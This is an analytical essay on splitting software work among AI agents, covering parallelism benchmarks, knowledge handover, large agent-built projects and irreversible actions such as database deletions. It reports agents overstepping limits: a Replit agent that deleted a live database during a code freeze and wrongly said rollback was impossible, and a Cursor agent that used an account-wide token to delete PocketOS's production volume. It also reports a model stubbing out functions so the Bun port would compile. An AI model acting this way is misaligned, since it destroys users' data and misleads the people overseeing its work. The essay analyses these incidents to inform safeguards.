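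The results for software repair are even weaker evidence. Because these tests were expensive, each combination of model and team attempted only 20 SWE-bench issues, so each score is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Averaged over eight models, the single agent solved 52.2% of issues and the hybrid teams 51.1%. Kim and colleagues rate these issues as fairly easy to divide and attribute the lack of improvement to the single agents' high scores. Across the benchmarks, they found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

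The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors are estimates of the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the text the agents produced. The task failure rate rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

### How much of a computer-use job can run in parallel?

Several studies from 2026 look at agents that operate ordinary software by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 233 such tasks by how their steps depended on one another. A planner could give parts of each task to up to five workers at once. To measure parallelism, the researchers divided the total number of steps by the number on the longest path, counting only the slowest worker's steps whenever several worked at the same time. A result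 of 1 means that nothing ran in parallel, and 5 is the maximum.

| Dependencies between the parts | Tasks | Average parallelism | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 2.19 | 45.7% |
| Some | 50 | 2.28 | 48.0% |
| Each part needs the one before | 19 | 1.09 | 47.4% |

Dependencies clearly limited parallel work, but the serial tasks had about the same success rate as the others. We can't use the table to estimate how common divisible tasks are, because Yu and colleagues built the collection to test parallel work and included few serial tasks. Teams did worst on tasks in which several workers had to edit one document, solving 10% of them, no more than the best single agent.

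Live software adds a constraint that text does not have. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* that workers can copy and combine files but cannot merge two running computers. If one worker logs in to a website and another opens an unsaved spreadsheet on a different virtual machine (a simulated computer), no standard operation produces a machine with both. The paper's system therefore keeps the steps that depend on the live machine in a single sequence, called the spine. Other workers gather information on separate machines, hand over their files and shut down.

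On 45 long web tasks, one agent working alone solved 28, and the complete system solved 33. A version with only the spine, in which successive workers each took over the machine from the last, solved 32. Splitting the tasks into consecutive pieces therefore produced most of the improvement without any parallel work, which fits the distinction between length and coupling. But the spine-only version took nearly three times as many actions as the single agent, so some of its four extra successes may be due to the larger budget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that researchers should credit teamwork only with the gains that remain when a single agent has the same resources. Kim and colleagues tried to meet that standard, but this comparison does not meet it.

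Zhang and colleagues had less success on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Their planner split off part of the work in 65 tasks, on which the teams averaged 0.16 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for a single agent. Nearly all of the difference came from 21 tasks on which the teams ran out of time. The planner often gave a separate worker a trivial job, such as reading a simple PDF.

The researchers then limited the division to parts that were independent and required substantial work. Only about 18% of the tasks, 19 in all, had such parts. On these, the teams scored 0.17 and the single agent 0.12, but the teams fully solved only one task and the single agent none, so the advantage is uncertain. The 18% figure also depends on one planner's judgement and one benchmark. Still, it suggests that far fewer tasks may be worth dividing than a planner can divide.

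*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) found a similar pattern across four benchmarks. Teams of agents solved 34.0% of the long web tasks that Zhang and colleagues also used, while a single agent solved 8.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks are mostly serial, the improvement was only 3.4 percentage points, and the typical time per task rose from 18.5 to 33.6 minutes.

Another test by Koh and colleagues bears more directly on whether people can divide work in advance. A manager model split each of 36 desktop tasks into parts and made a plan showing which parts depended on which. The team solved 10 tasks when the manager could not change this plan, one more than a single agent solved. It solved 17 when the manager could make up to five changes after seeing results, and 21 with up to ten.

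Many of the changes added another attempt at a part that had failed, so a simple retry loop might have achieved some of the improvement. In a test of this, a single agent could restart up to eight times, stopping as soon as the benchmark's own grader reported success. The team still solved more tasks for the same number of actions, up to a total of about 200. The manager's ability also mattered. The workers used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, while the manager was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4-mini as manager, the team solved only 12 tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a capable model review each result and decide what the workers should do next.

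## Can work be divided among workers who each know only part of the project?

Koh and colleagues' manager model could revise its plan because it received the result of every part, while each worker needed information only about its own part. In a large software project, a worker making even a small change may need to know why the code is structured as it is, which oddities are deliberate and what others have already tried. The written record of this may be too long to fit in one request, or nobody may have written it down.

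Suppose the payments export adds two extra zeros to one supplier's account number. This looks like a mistake, but the engineer who added the zeros remembers that the bank rejects the supplier's payments without them. He never wrote that down, so a worker asked to "tidy up the formatting code" would probably delete the zeros.

### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, justify why each part of the code is the way it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing design. Naur thought written rules could not replace this last ability, because it depends on recognising that the new demand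 resembles something the program already does.

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The original group gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, the second group repeatedly proposed patches that ignored what the existing design could already do, including features that the documents discussed at length. The original group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Other programmers later extended the compiler for years without the original group's help. The original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

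Naur was describing his experience and did not measure anything. But his example suggests that better documents would not solve the problem, since the second group had the relevant facts and failed to see that they applied.

One reply is that programmers can record much of their knowledge in forms that are hard to ignore. In the payments export, a comment could explain the extra zeros, and a test could fail if anyone removed them. A type, which tells the compiler what kind of value is allowed, could stop other code from sending the bank an account number in the wrong form. The test and the type protect the export even from a worker who has never heard of the bank's rule. But they work only for knowledge that somebody thought to record. A patch can also pass every test and still make the next change harder, as the patches in Naur's example did.

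### Programmers who worked for minutes at a time

bshlgrs (2017) proposed a game called relay programming, in which people take short turns at a hard problem. The suggested example came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles for programmers. It asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The post's author expected to make little progress in ten minutes but was 75% confident of solving the puzzle in five hours, which is the length of thirty ten-minute turns.

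Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult thinking into small contributions, ran a relay in which each player worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed on their work and notes. Players solved some of the problems this way. They spent some turns cleaning up the notes and working out clear next steps, and some problems seemed out of reach for people with only ten minutes each. Perhaps those problems required an idea that took longer than ten minutes to develop, so each player ran out of time before reaching it.

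The cube puzzle, like the Towers of Hanoi, is much easier to hand over than a large program because its main idea fits in one sentence: sort the digits of each cube and look for five cubes that give the same result. A player who reads that sentence can write the program without knowing how anyone came up with the idea.

Thomas LaToza and colleagues tried a different division in *Microtask Programming: Building Software with a Crowd* (2014). Their system, CrowdCode, generated small tasks, such as writing one function or one test, and tracked dependencies between pieces of code. When a worker changed a piece, the system flagged the pieces that relied on it and created any follow-up tasks. In a small study, 12 workers wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 person-hours. So people can build a working program through tasks that each focus on one piece, and software can generate many of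 those tasks. But one person could read 480 lines in an afternoon, so the study can't show what happens when a program is too big for anyone to read.

### What it costs to be new to a project

Kwa and colleagues measured the value of familiarity more directly, using a small set of issues from the private code of their own organisation, METR. Skilled contractors who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On several issues, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed between 69 and 93 minutes.

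The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than one would expect from the maintainers'. They failed all 30 attempts at one issue that took a maintainer five minutes. The models date from early 2025, so their failures are poor evidence about current systems, but the gap between contractors and maintainers does not depend on which models were tested.

Familiarity may not explain all of that gap, because the maintainers may also have been better programmers or have thought about the issues before timing began. A useful follow-up would give half the contractors an hour's worth of notes the maintainers had written before choosing the issues. If those contractors finished in ten minutes, the missing knowledge was easy to hand over but nobody had done so. If they still took an hour, Naur's pessimism would look better founded.

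### Passing knowledge from one model call to the next

Each new call to a model is like a new player's turn in the relay, because the model has only its training and whatever the scaffolding puts in the prompt. Often, the model summarises its work when the context window fills up and continues from the summary. But it has to predict what later steps will need when it writes that summary.

*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a limit on how reliably details can be recovered from a summary of earlier work. Suppose a job has produced *N* unrelated notes of *k* bits each, and the prompt has room for *B* bits. After the model has written its summary, a later step needs the exact contents of one note, chosen at random. The chance of getting them right is at most *B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*. With 100 notes of 1,000 bits each and room for 10,000 bits, that is about 10%.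 If the notes stay on disk and the prompt lists their locations, the answer can always be right, as long as the list and one note fit in the prompt. Real notes overlap and some are obviously more important than others, so a good summary will beat this limit, but it may still leave out a detail that a later step needs.

The VISTA system moves older material out of the prompt without deleting it. It also shows the model a table of each text block's size and age, along with the amount of space left. On LOCA-Bench, whose tasks can generate around a million tokens of history, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 of 75 tasks with VISTA and 17 with a plain agent loop. Claude Code, a commercial harness, solved 32.

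Another approach rebuilds the prompt at every step from the files in a working folder and the ten most recent actions. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to read, summarise and rate 80 research papers. The table gives the average number of papers the agents covered.

| Model | State kept in files | History compressed into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 27.7 |
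| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |

The difference is huge, but the task was a list of 80 separate pieces. A short script could have sent each paper to a fresh call with no need to remember the others. A paper also counted as covered if its summary contained a single statement based on its contents. The result shows how easily a worker with a compressed history can lose track of a list, but not that files can convey an understanding of a program.

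*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a system for simulating how structures respond to loads, handles steps that depend on one another. An agent first writes a plan that gives each step an objective, an approach and a check. As the agent moves between writing, checking and correcting a step, the harness rebuilds the prompt from files, which include failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six problems, and the prompt stayed within bounds however long the run was. But the files did not contain everything, and the agent could also ask an engineer questions when it was stuck or a decision needed engineering judgement. In these tests, another model played the engineer.

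Under the substitution test, the size of recorded knowledge is mostly a limit of scaffolding. Search can't find knowledge that is only in somebody's head, but a worker can still get it by asking the right person a bounded question, if they realise there is something to ask. The rule "before deleting an unexplained exception, ask whoever added it" would save the two zeros without an agent loop. A rule like that wouldn't have been enough for Naur's second group, who didn't recognise that the existing design had an answer to their problem.

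### Bun: converting half a million lines

The largest software projects built with AI in 2026 were a harder test of these methods. The companies behind the projects wrote most of the accounts of them, so the accounts are better evidence of what the workers did than of how good the results were.

The port of Bun began with 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner ran and supervised about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Besides the porting guide, the copies shared a table of "lifetimes", which recorded how long the data in each field had to remain valid. Rust's compiler checks lifetimes, but many of them were only implicit in the Zig code. One model traced each difficult field through the program and proposed a lifetime, and two others checked the proposal for mistakes. Separate workers needed this table to convert files without each having to reconstruct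 how the rest of the program used them.

Most of the workflows followed the same loop: one model made a change, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Sumner chose each workflow's purpose and had Claude edit the loop when something went wrong, so a person made many of the larger choices about what to do next.

The reviewers were deliberately given limited information. In one example, a reviewer who saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, found that the program would free the same piece of memory twice. Partial knowledge can be an advantage in checking because someone who has followed the author's reasoning may be more inclined to accept it.

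The next requests came from about 16,000 compiler errors, which a program grouped by component and file. After that came Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so ran against the new version as it had against the old one. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the suite eventually passed on all six platforms. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

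At first, workers sharing a folder used Git commands that disturbed each other's unfinished changes, until Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. The finished port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One of them came from a failed handover. The port used 64 as a placeholder for the size of a block of memory, with a comment that a later phase would fill in the proper value, but nobody had the job of acting on the comment and the placeholder stayed. As a result, the maximum number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

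### A C compiler with no coordinator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes a project with much less central direction. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment), and the agent had no memory of earlier sessions. Agents learned the project's state from the code and from progress files that earlier agents had updated. To claim a task, an agent added a file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second agent choose again.

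Splitting the job among sixteen agents worked well while many tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel gave them only one pass-or-fail test, so all sixteen found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

Carlini changed the test so that the job could be divided among agents. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents look for different bugs. A few faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required a further search.

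The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used and could build a working Linux kernel, though it had to call GCC for one startup stage on ordinary PCs. Its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke old ones, and Carlini tried to remove several limitations but didn't fully succeed. This resembles the decay of the compiler in Naur's paper, but the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could also explain it. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once implementation is automated.

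### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, first had its agents coordinate through a shared file, like Carlini's task folder, while building a web browser. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents forgot to release their locks on the file, and that twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. A version without locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser, and no agent was responsible for the whole project.

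The company then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the new system, in which a planner divides the goal into tasks and passes large areas to planners below it. A worker knows only its own task and edits its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends its planner a note covering what it did, what it found and any concerns. The planner can then create new tasks, so workers don't need to understand the whole project as long as another agent keeps updating its own understanding of it.

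This system ran for a week and made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. Lin found that requiring error-free code at every commit nearly stopped the work, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix the same small mistake. He therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and suggests a final clean-up before any release. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). An earlier, simpler version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on his initial instructions.

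Planners can also disagree without knowing it. In a later project, Cursor had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, and found that two planners sometimes designed the same feature differently in different places. Cursor now has agents record such decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document, and the compiler checks the link. This comes close to the reply to Naur, since a worker's code can't depend on a document that doesn't exist. The agents also maintain a "field guide" of surprising discoveries, which every new agent receives. Its fixed maximum length seems wise, because in a smaller attempt to build SQLite with several agents, kiankyars (2026) found shared notes essential but ended up with an enormous progress file.

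The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours when it used Grok 4.5, while the new one stayed below 1,000. We can't credit the design documents with the whole reduction, because Cursor also replaced its version control system and added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts.

### Did an existing program supply the specification?

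These projects may have been easy to divide because somebody had already decided what the software should do. The projects differed in how much the workers received.

| Project | What defined correct behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | The old program, its test suite and a porting guide | Passed the whole suite, with 19 known regressions |
| C compiler | Public test suites and GCC for comparison | Passed 99% of most suites, but produced slow code |
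| SQLite in Rust | An 835-page manual | Passed 100% of a hidden test suite |
| Web browser | Broad instructions to implement web standards | "Kind of works" |

The Bun port fits this explanation best. Workers who were unsure what a function should do could find the answer in the Zig version, and the old test suite could catch many of their mistakes. Having something to compare with also mattered a lot in the kernel work, where sixteen agents did no better than one until Carlini brought in GCC.

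The SQLite project shows that agents don't need access to an existing program or its tests. Cursor withheld the source code, the tests, the finished program and internet access. All four combinations of models that Cursor tried with the new system eventually passed every test in a suite of millions of database queries, which the agents did not know existed. However, the manual was an unusually complete specification because it described a finished product, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training. The suite also checked only the answers to queries, which leaves out much of what people want from a database, such as keeping their data safe in a power cut.

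The browser had the vaguest instructions and the weakest result. Lin reports that the instruction to implement the standards led agents deep into features that few websites use, and that they gave too little attention to speed until he explicitly asked for it. But the browser was a harder job, and Cursor built it with older models and an older harness, so the comparison is loose. A broader version of the explanation still holds. The successful projects had a detailed account of what the software should do, whether in code, tests or prose, and none required finding out what users wanted.

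A specification of behaviour does not determine how the program should work inside, which is the part of Naur's theory that matters for later changes. The Bun port avoided this problem by copying the old structure almost line by line. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, so his team could keep using what it already knew. The SQLite agents had no such structure to copy. With the old system and a Fable 5 planner, they wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine, compared with 9,908 with the new system. Very different designs could therefore pass the tests.

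To test Naur's claim, someone could ask new agents to add a feature that affects many parts of the finished SQLite code. All of them would get the code and its tests, and some would also get the design documents and the field guide. If the documents led to smaller changes and fewer broken features, they would be conveying some of what Naur thought only people could carry. If both groups added patches that ignored the existing design, the agents with the documents would be like Naur's second group, which had the relevant facts but didn't know which ones applied.

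## Do irreversible side effects call for an agent?

A bad patch to the SQLite code would do little lasting harm, because Git would still have the previous version. Other mistakes in software work can't be undone. If the engineer repairing the payments export tests it against the bank's live server, the bank may pay every supplier a second time, and deleting the test file afterwards won't reverse the payments.

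There are two reasons to think that irreversible steps prevent work from being divided into tool-sized pieces. First, a worker can't retry the step in isolation. A loop of trying, testing and undoing can rescue a long chain of slightly unreliable steps only if the undo works. Second, the step's safety depends on the state of the whole system when it runs. "Delete this volume" (a virtual disk) is a short, bounded request. It is harmless if nothing uses the disk but disastrous if the live database is on it, and someone who writes the request on Monday can't know which will be true on Thursday. So the worker apparently has to check the system and decide whether to go ahead, which sounds like a job for an agent.

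The opposite argument is that an agent loop is good at acting, seeing what went wrong and correcting it, and that this ability helps least when a mistake can't be corrected. On this view, irreversible effects are a reason to plan and rehearse, and to stop between bounded steps so that someone can approve the next one.

The second argument is mostly right, but the first is right that a person or program must check the current state of the system just before the irreversible step. Whether the step calls for an agent depends on whether that check involves open-ended choice.

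### Undone, compensated or permanent

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the usual way of sorting these effects to database research from 1987. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through the screen, uses a simple version with three classes.

- **Undone.** The worker can restore the earlier state completely. Edits to files under version control belong here, as does text in an unsent draft.
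- **Compensated.** A second action offsets the first, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. The customer may still have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.
- **Permanent.** Nothing restores the earlier state. Examples are data deleted without a backup and a disclosed secret. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't make a leaked list of salaries private again.

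A fixed workflow can include compensation. In a *saga*, an idea from 1987, each step has an action that offsets it, and if a later step fails, a program runs those actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that has a model write the offsetting actions while it builds the workflow. But few agent systems can reverse their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability and that undoing external effects, such as payments, is rarer still.

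How reversible an action is can depend on its surroundings. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the old state by itself, so deleting a remote file is irreversible even if the storage company keeps copies. *Revisable by Design* also treats an action as irreversible when compensating for it would cost too much. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some commands might be reversible only within a time limit, and that a cloud service might undo an action without refunding the payment. It proposes that services offer an "undo" for each command where they can and state any deadline in their reply.

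If tools reliably labeled how reversible their calls are, a planner could mark the dangerous steps before work began. *Revisable by Design* assumes something close to this when it treats a task's mix of classes as fixed by its tools and known in advance. In practice, the labels may be wrong or missing. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a shared way for tools to declare how reversible each call is, notes that an existing standard warns users not to trust such labels unless they trust the source.

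### Making a database migration reversible

A database *migration* changes the structure of stored data. Suppose the payments table stores each supplier's name and payment reference in one column, separated by a comma, and the team wants two columns. A script could take the text before the first comma as the name and the text after the last comma as the reference, then delete the old column. For a supplier called "Hill, Ross & Co", the script would store only "Hill" and destroy the rest of the name. Deleting the old column would also break the nightly export, which still reads it.

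A *two-phase schema change* puts off the destructive part. The first phase only adds things, and the second removes what the programs no longer need:

1. Add two empty columns, which existing programs ignore.
2. Change the programs so that they write every new payment to the old column and the new ones.
3. Fill in the new columns for older payments and compare them with the originals.
4. Switch the export to the new columns, for a few suppliers first and then for all of them.
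5. Some weeks later, make a backup and delete the old column.

Until the fifth step, the team can revert by switching the export back to the old column. The comparison in step 3 should reveal the problem with Hill, Ross & Co while the original text still exists. Each step, and the check that must pass before the next one, is fairly easy to write down in advance.

Other methods cover different parts of the risk.

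| Method | Use in the migration | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy of the database to restore if the change fails | Payments recorded after the copy |
| Transaction | Group several changes so that all take effect or none do | Effects outside the database, such as an upload to the bank |
| Dry run | List the changes the script would make, without making them | Faults that appear only when the changes run |
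| Idempotent operation | Copy rows in a way that has the same result once or twice, so the script can restart after a crash | A wrong rule for splitting the text |
| Staged release | Switch a few suppliers first | Harm to those suppliers |

Idempotence would also help with the double payments. If every payment carried a unique number and the bank ignored any payment whose number it had already received, sending the file twice would not pay anyone twice. The engineer could then retry a failed upload with an ordinary programmed loop.

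Commercial tools now automate several of these methods. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes version 8 of Prisma, a database management tool. Each operation in a migration includes one check that runs before it and another that runs after it. If the operation's result is already in place, Prisma skips it. Prisma starts a migration only if the database is at the exact version the migration was written for, and the plan labels any operation that would destroy data. None of these checks requires a model to choose anything. Prisma's maker published this account and gives no failure rates, so it is evidence of what a tool can check, but not of how many accidents the checks prevent.

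### A rehearsal that erased the real database

The team could also rehearse the migration on a copy of the live database, but this is safe only if the copy is separate. Older versions of Prisma, for example, use a *shadow database*, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes as a temporary second database for detecting problems such as potential data loss. Prisma wipes it at the start of each run, so using the live database as the shadow database would erase the live data.

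In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a live database as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The database belonged to a personal project, and the developer had given the agent access to it. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). Antipov blames both the model's mistake and the lack of isolation, restricted permissions and manual confirmation.

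In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a user called azarapersi describes losing a live database in the same way and doesn't mention an agent. A program that rejected any shadow database URL pointing to a known live database would probably have prevented both accidents.

### What is a rehearsal worth?

Suppose the migration has a 5% chance of destroying data that would take 200 hours to reconstruct. The expected loss is 0.05 × 200, or 10 hours. A one-hour rehearsal that catches 80% of these failures cuts the chance to 1% and the expected loss to 2 hours. Including the rehearsal, the total is 3 hours.

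A rehearsal is worthwhile if the chance of failure, times the share of failures the rehearsal catches, times the hours a failure would waste, is greater than the hours the rehearsal takes. If a failure would waste 200 hours, a one-hour rehearsal that catches 80% of failures is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.625%, or one in 160.

An easy way to undo mistakes changes this calculation. If the team can make a backup in half an hour and restore it in four hours, trying the migration without a rehearsal takes an expected 0.5 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.7 hours. Adding the rehearsal would raise the total to 1.54 hours, so trial and error takes less time when mistakes are easy to reverse. This assumes that the backup works and that someone notices the failure quickly. The average also treats 200 separate one-hour losses the same as a single 200-hour loss, though a small company might survive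 the first and not the second.

The 20% of failures that a rehearsal misses will often involve state that the copy lacks. For example, a copy of the payments database won't reproduce the backup that another team starts at 2 a.m. More rehearsals on the same copy wouldn't catch these failures.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own customers. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one using the surrounding instructions and conversation. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions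 or required human approval.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, so it doesn't show how many jobs include an irreversible step. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Real calls are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but the example shows how a tiny share of calls could affect a large share of jobs. Counting calls also gives jobs with many repeated file edits more weight in Anthropic's sample than counting jobs would.

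Anthropic says that it couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and that privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The classification is also difficult in principle, because whether a deletion is permanent can depend on the storage company's backup policy, which may not appear in the conversation. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, so the share could easily be different now.

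### Two deletions and the safeguards they lacked

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, which offers tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

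The main missing safeguard was a separation between the development and production (live) databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was introducing this separation automatically, along with better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The freeze had evidently not blocked the agent's commands. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. An action can therefore look permanent because someone relied on a wrong answer about whether it could be undone.

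The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with one command to its hosting provider, Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an account-wide access token on the user's machine, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately.

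Railway staff already knew that the 48-hour window for undoing deletions covered only those made through the dashboard. An employee explains this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread about a volume deleted on April 13. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API, so the same command became reversible with no change to the model.

Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, but restoring the database did not undo the disruption the deletion had already caused. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who were arriving to collect their cars.

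*It took 9 seconds* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the agent later said it had guessed the deletion would affect only a staging environment, which is used for pre-release testing. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but such a guess would explain the command. If the agent did guess, the volume's real role was hidden state that it could have looked up. The agent loop allowed that check but didn't require it.

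In both of these cases, the agent chose the destructive step, and the remedies were separate databases, narrower permissions and a way to undo changes. This is evidence against the idea that an agent loop is itself the safeguard. We can't infer from these cases how often agents delete live data, since spectacular failures are more likely to be reported.

### Approval for one exact version

The PocketOS volume shows why a check has to use the current state of the system. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build that check into the release process for MewDesign, a commercial design product. Five agent loops plan, write and review the code and release it to a test environment. A person's approval names the action, the target and the exact version of the code, and it works only once. Any change to the code invalidates the approval.

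In one example, the process had already released a version to the test environment when a reviewer's findings led to a new commit, which cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence. An hour later, the reviewing loop detected that the latest automated tests still referred to an earlier state of the project, so it stopped instead of accepting their result. The program only had to compare version numbers, not judge whether the new version was close enough to the old one.

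Authorisation can therefore depend on current external state without requiring goal-directed choice. But a version number describes only the code, not a lock on the database or a job that another team has just started. Someone has to anticipate such conditions and add separate checks for them. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the state can change between the check and the action.

Their process applies a similar idea after the action. When a server accepts a request to release new code, this shows only that the request arrived, so the process also checks which version is running and whether it is healthy. Before repeating an interrupted step, the process looks for signs that the step already took effect, which helps avoid a second release.

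The evidence is thin. Five proposed changes reached the stage that requires approval for an exact version, and of those, three went on to test releases and two stopped. The system's main designer did the analysis, which included no comparison with another process. MewDesign also leaves the riskiest steps to humans, including database migrations, writes to live data and production releases.

### When waiting does damage too

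Rehearsal and approval take time, and that delay may be harmful during a live incident. Suppose the engineer has a repair that would end an outage, with the same 5% chance of a 200-hour loss as before. Each hour of the outage does damage equal to 20 hours of work. Applying the repair at once has an expected loss of 10 hours. Rehearsing it first takes one hour of work, adds 20 hours of damage and leaves 2 hours of expected loss, for a total of 23. The rehearsal prevents 8 hours of expected loss but takes one hour of work, so it is worthwhile only if the delay does less than 7 hours of damage.

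Teams can prepare for many such incidents by writing and approving emergency steps in advance, such as cancelling a leaked password or moving users to a spare server. Trial and error also remains practical if the emergency steps are reversible. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS that makes repairs in bounded transactions, saves the state before each one and undoes the transaction if a measure of severity gets worse. This is close to a programmed loop of "try, test, undo", even if a model proposes the repairs.

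In the remaining cases, both acting and waiting have permanent effects, and nobody has prepared the options. Suppose the payments export stops halfway through its upload at 3:00, the bank's deadline is 6:00, and the bank's server doesn't report what it received. If the engineer sends the file again, some suppliers may get paid twice, but if she waits, staff may not get their wages on time. She might find a phone number for the bank's night desk, or discover that she can send the wages separately. Each discovery changes what she should try next, and she has to decide when to stop looking.

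Under the substitution test, this task needs goal-directed choice, but mainly because the engineer lacks information and the deadline is close. If she knew exactly what the bank had received, sending the rest would be a tool-sized piece, even if the payments were irreversible. A person can make the choices here because there are three hours to make them. If an intruder were deleting records every second, a person who had to approve each step might be too slow. Even then, the company could authorise a program in advance to disconnect the database from the network, which is easy to reverse and would give the engineer time to think.

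## What happens when requirements change during the work?

In a lot of software work, the definition of success changes before the job is finished, and some of the pieces planned at the start turn out to be the wrong ones. The engineer deciding whether to send the payments file again didn't have this problem, because she knew that success meant the bank paying each supplier once.

Suppose the finance manager asks for a daily morning report on the payments that the export sent overnight. An engineer divides the job into four requests: read the night's payments from the log, add up the totals, lay out the report, and email it. The requirements could then change in three ways.

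The manager may have forgotten to mention that the company pays some suppliers in euros, so the worker doesn't know whether to convert those payments to pounds in the totals. She could answer that in a minute. If the worker guesses wrong instead, someone has to redo the totals and part of the layout, but the other two pieces are still good.

She may also learn what she wants by seeing a version. When the first report arrives, she notices that she skips the totals and looks only for payments that failed. She needs a list of failures, with the name of the person who can fix each one. She didn't know this when she made the request, so a longer interview would probably not have revealed it. The totals are now useless, and the job needs a new piece that works out who can fix each failure.

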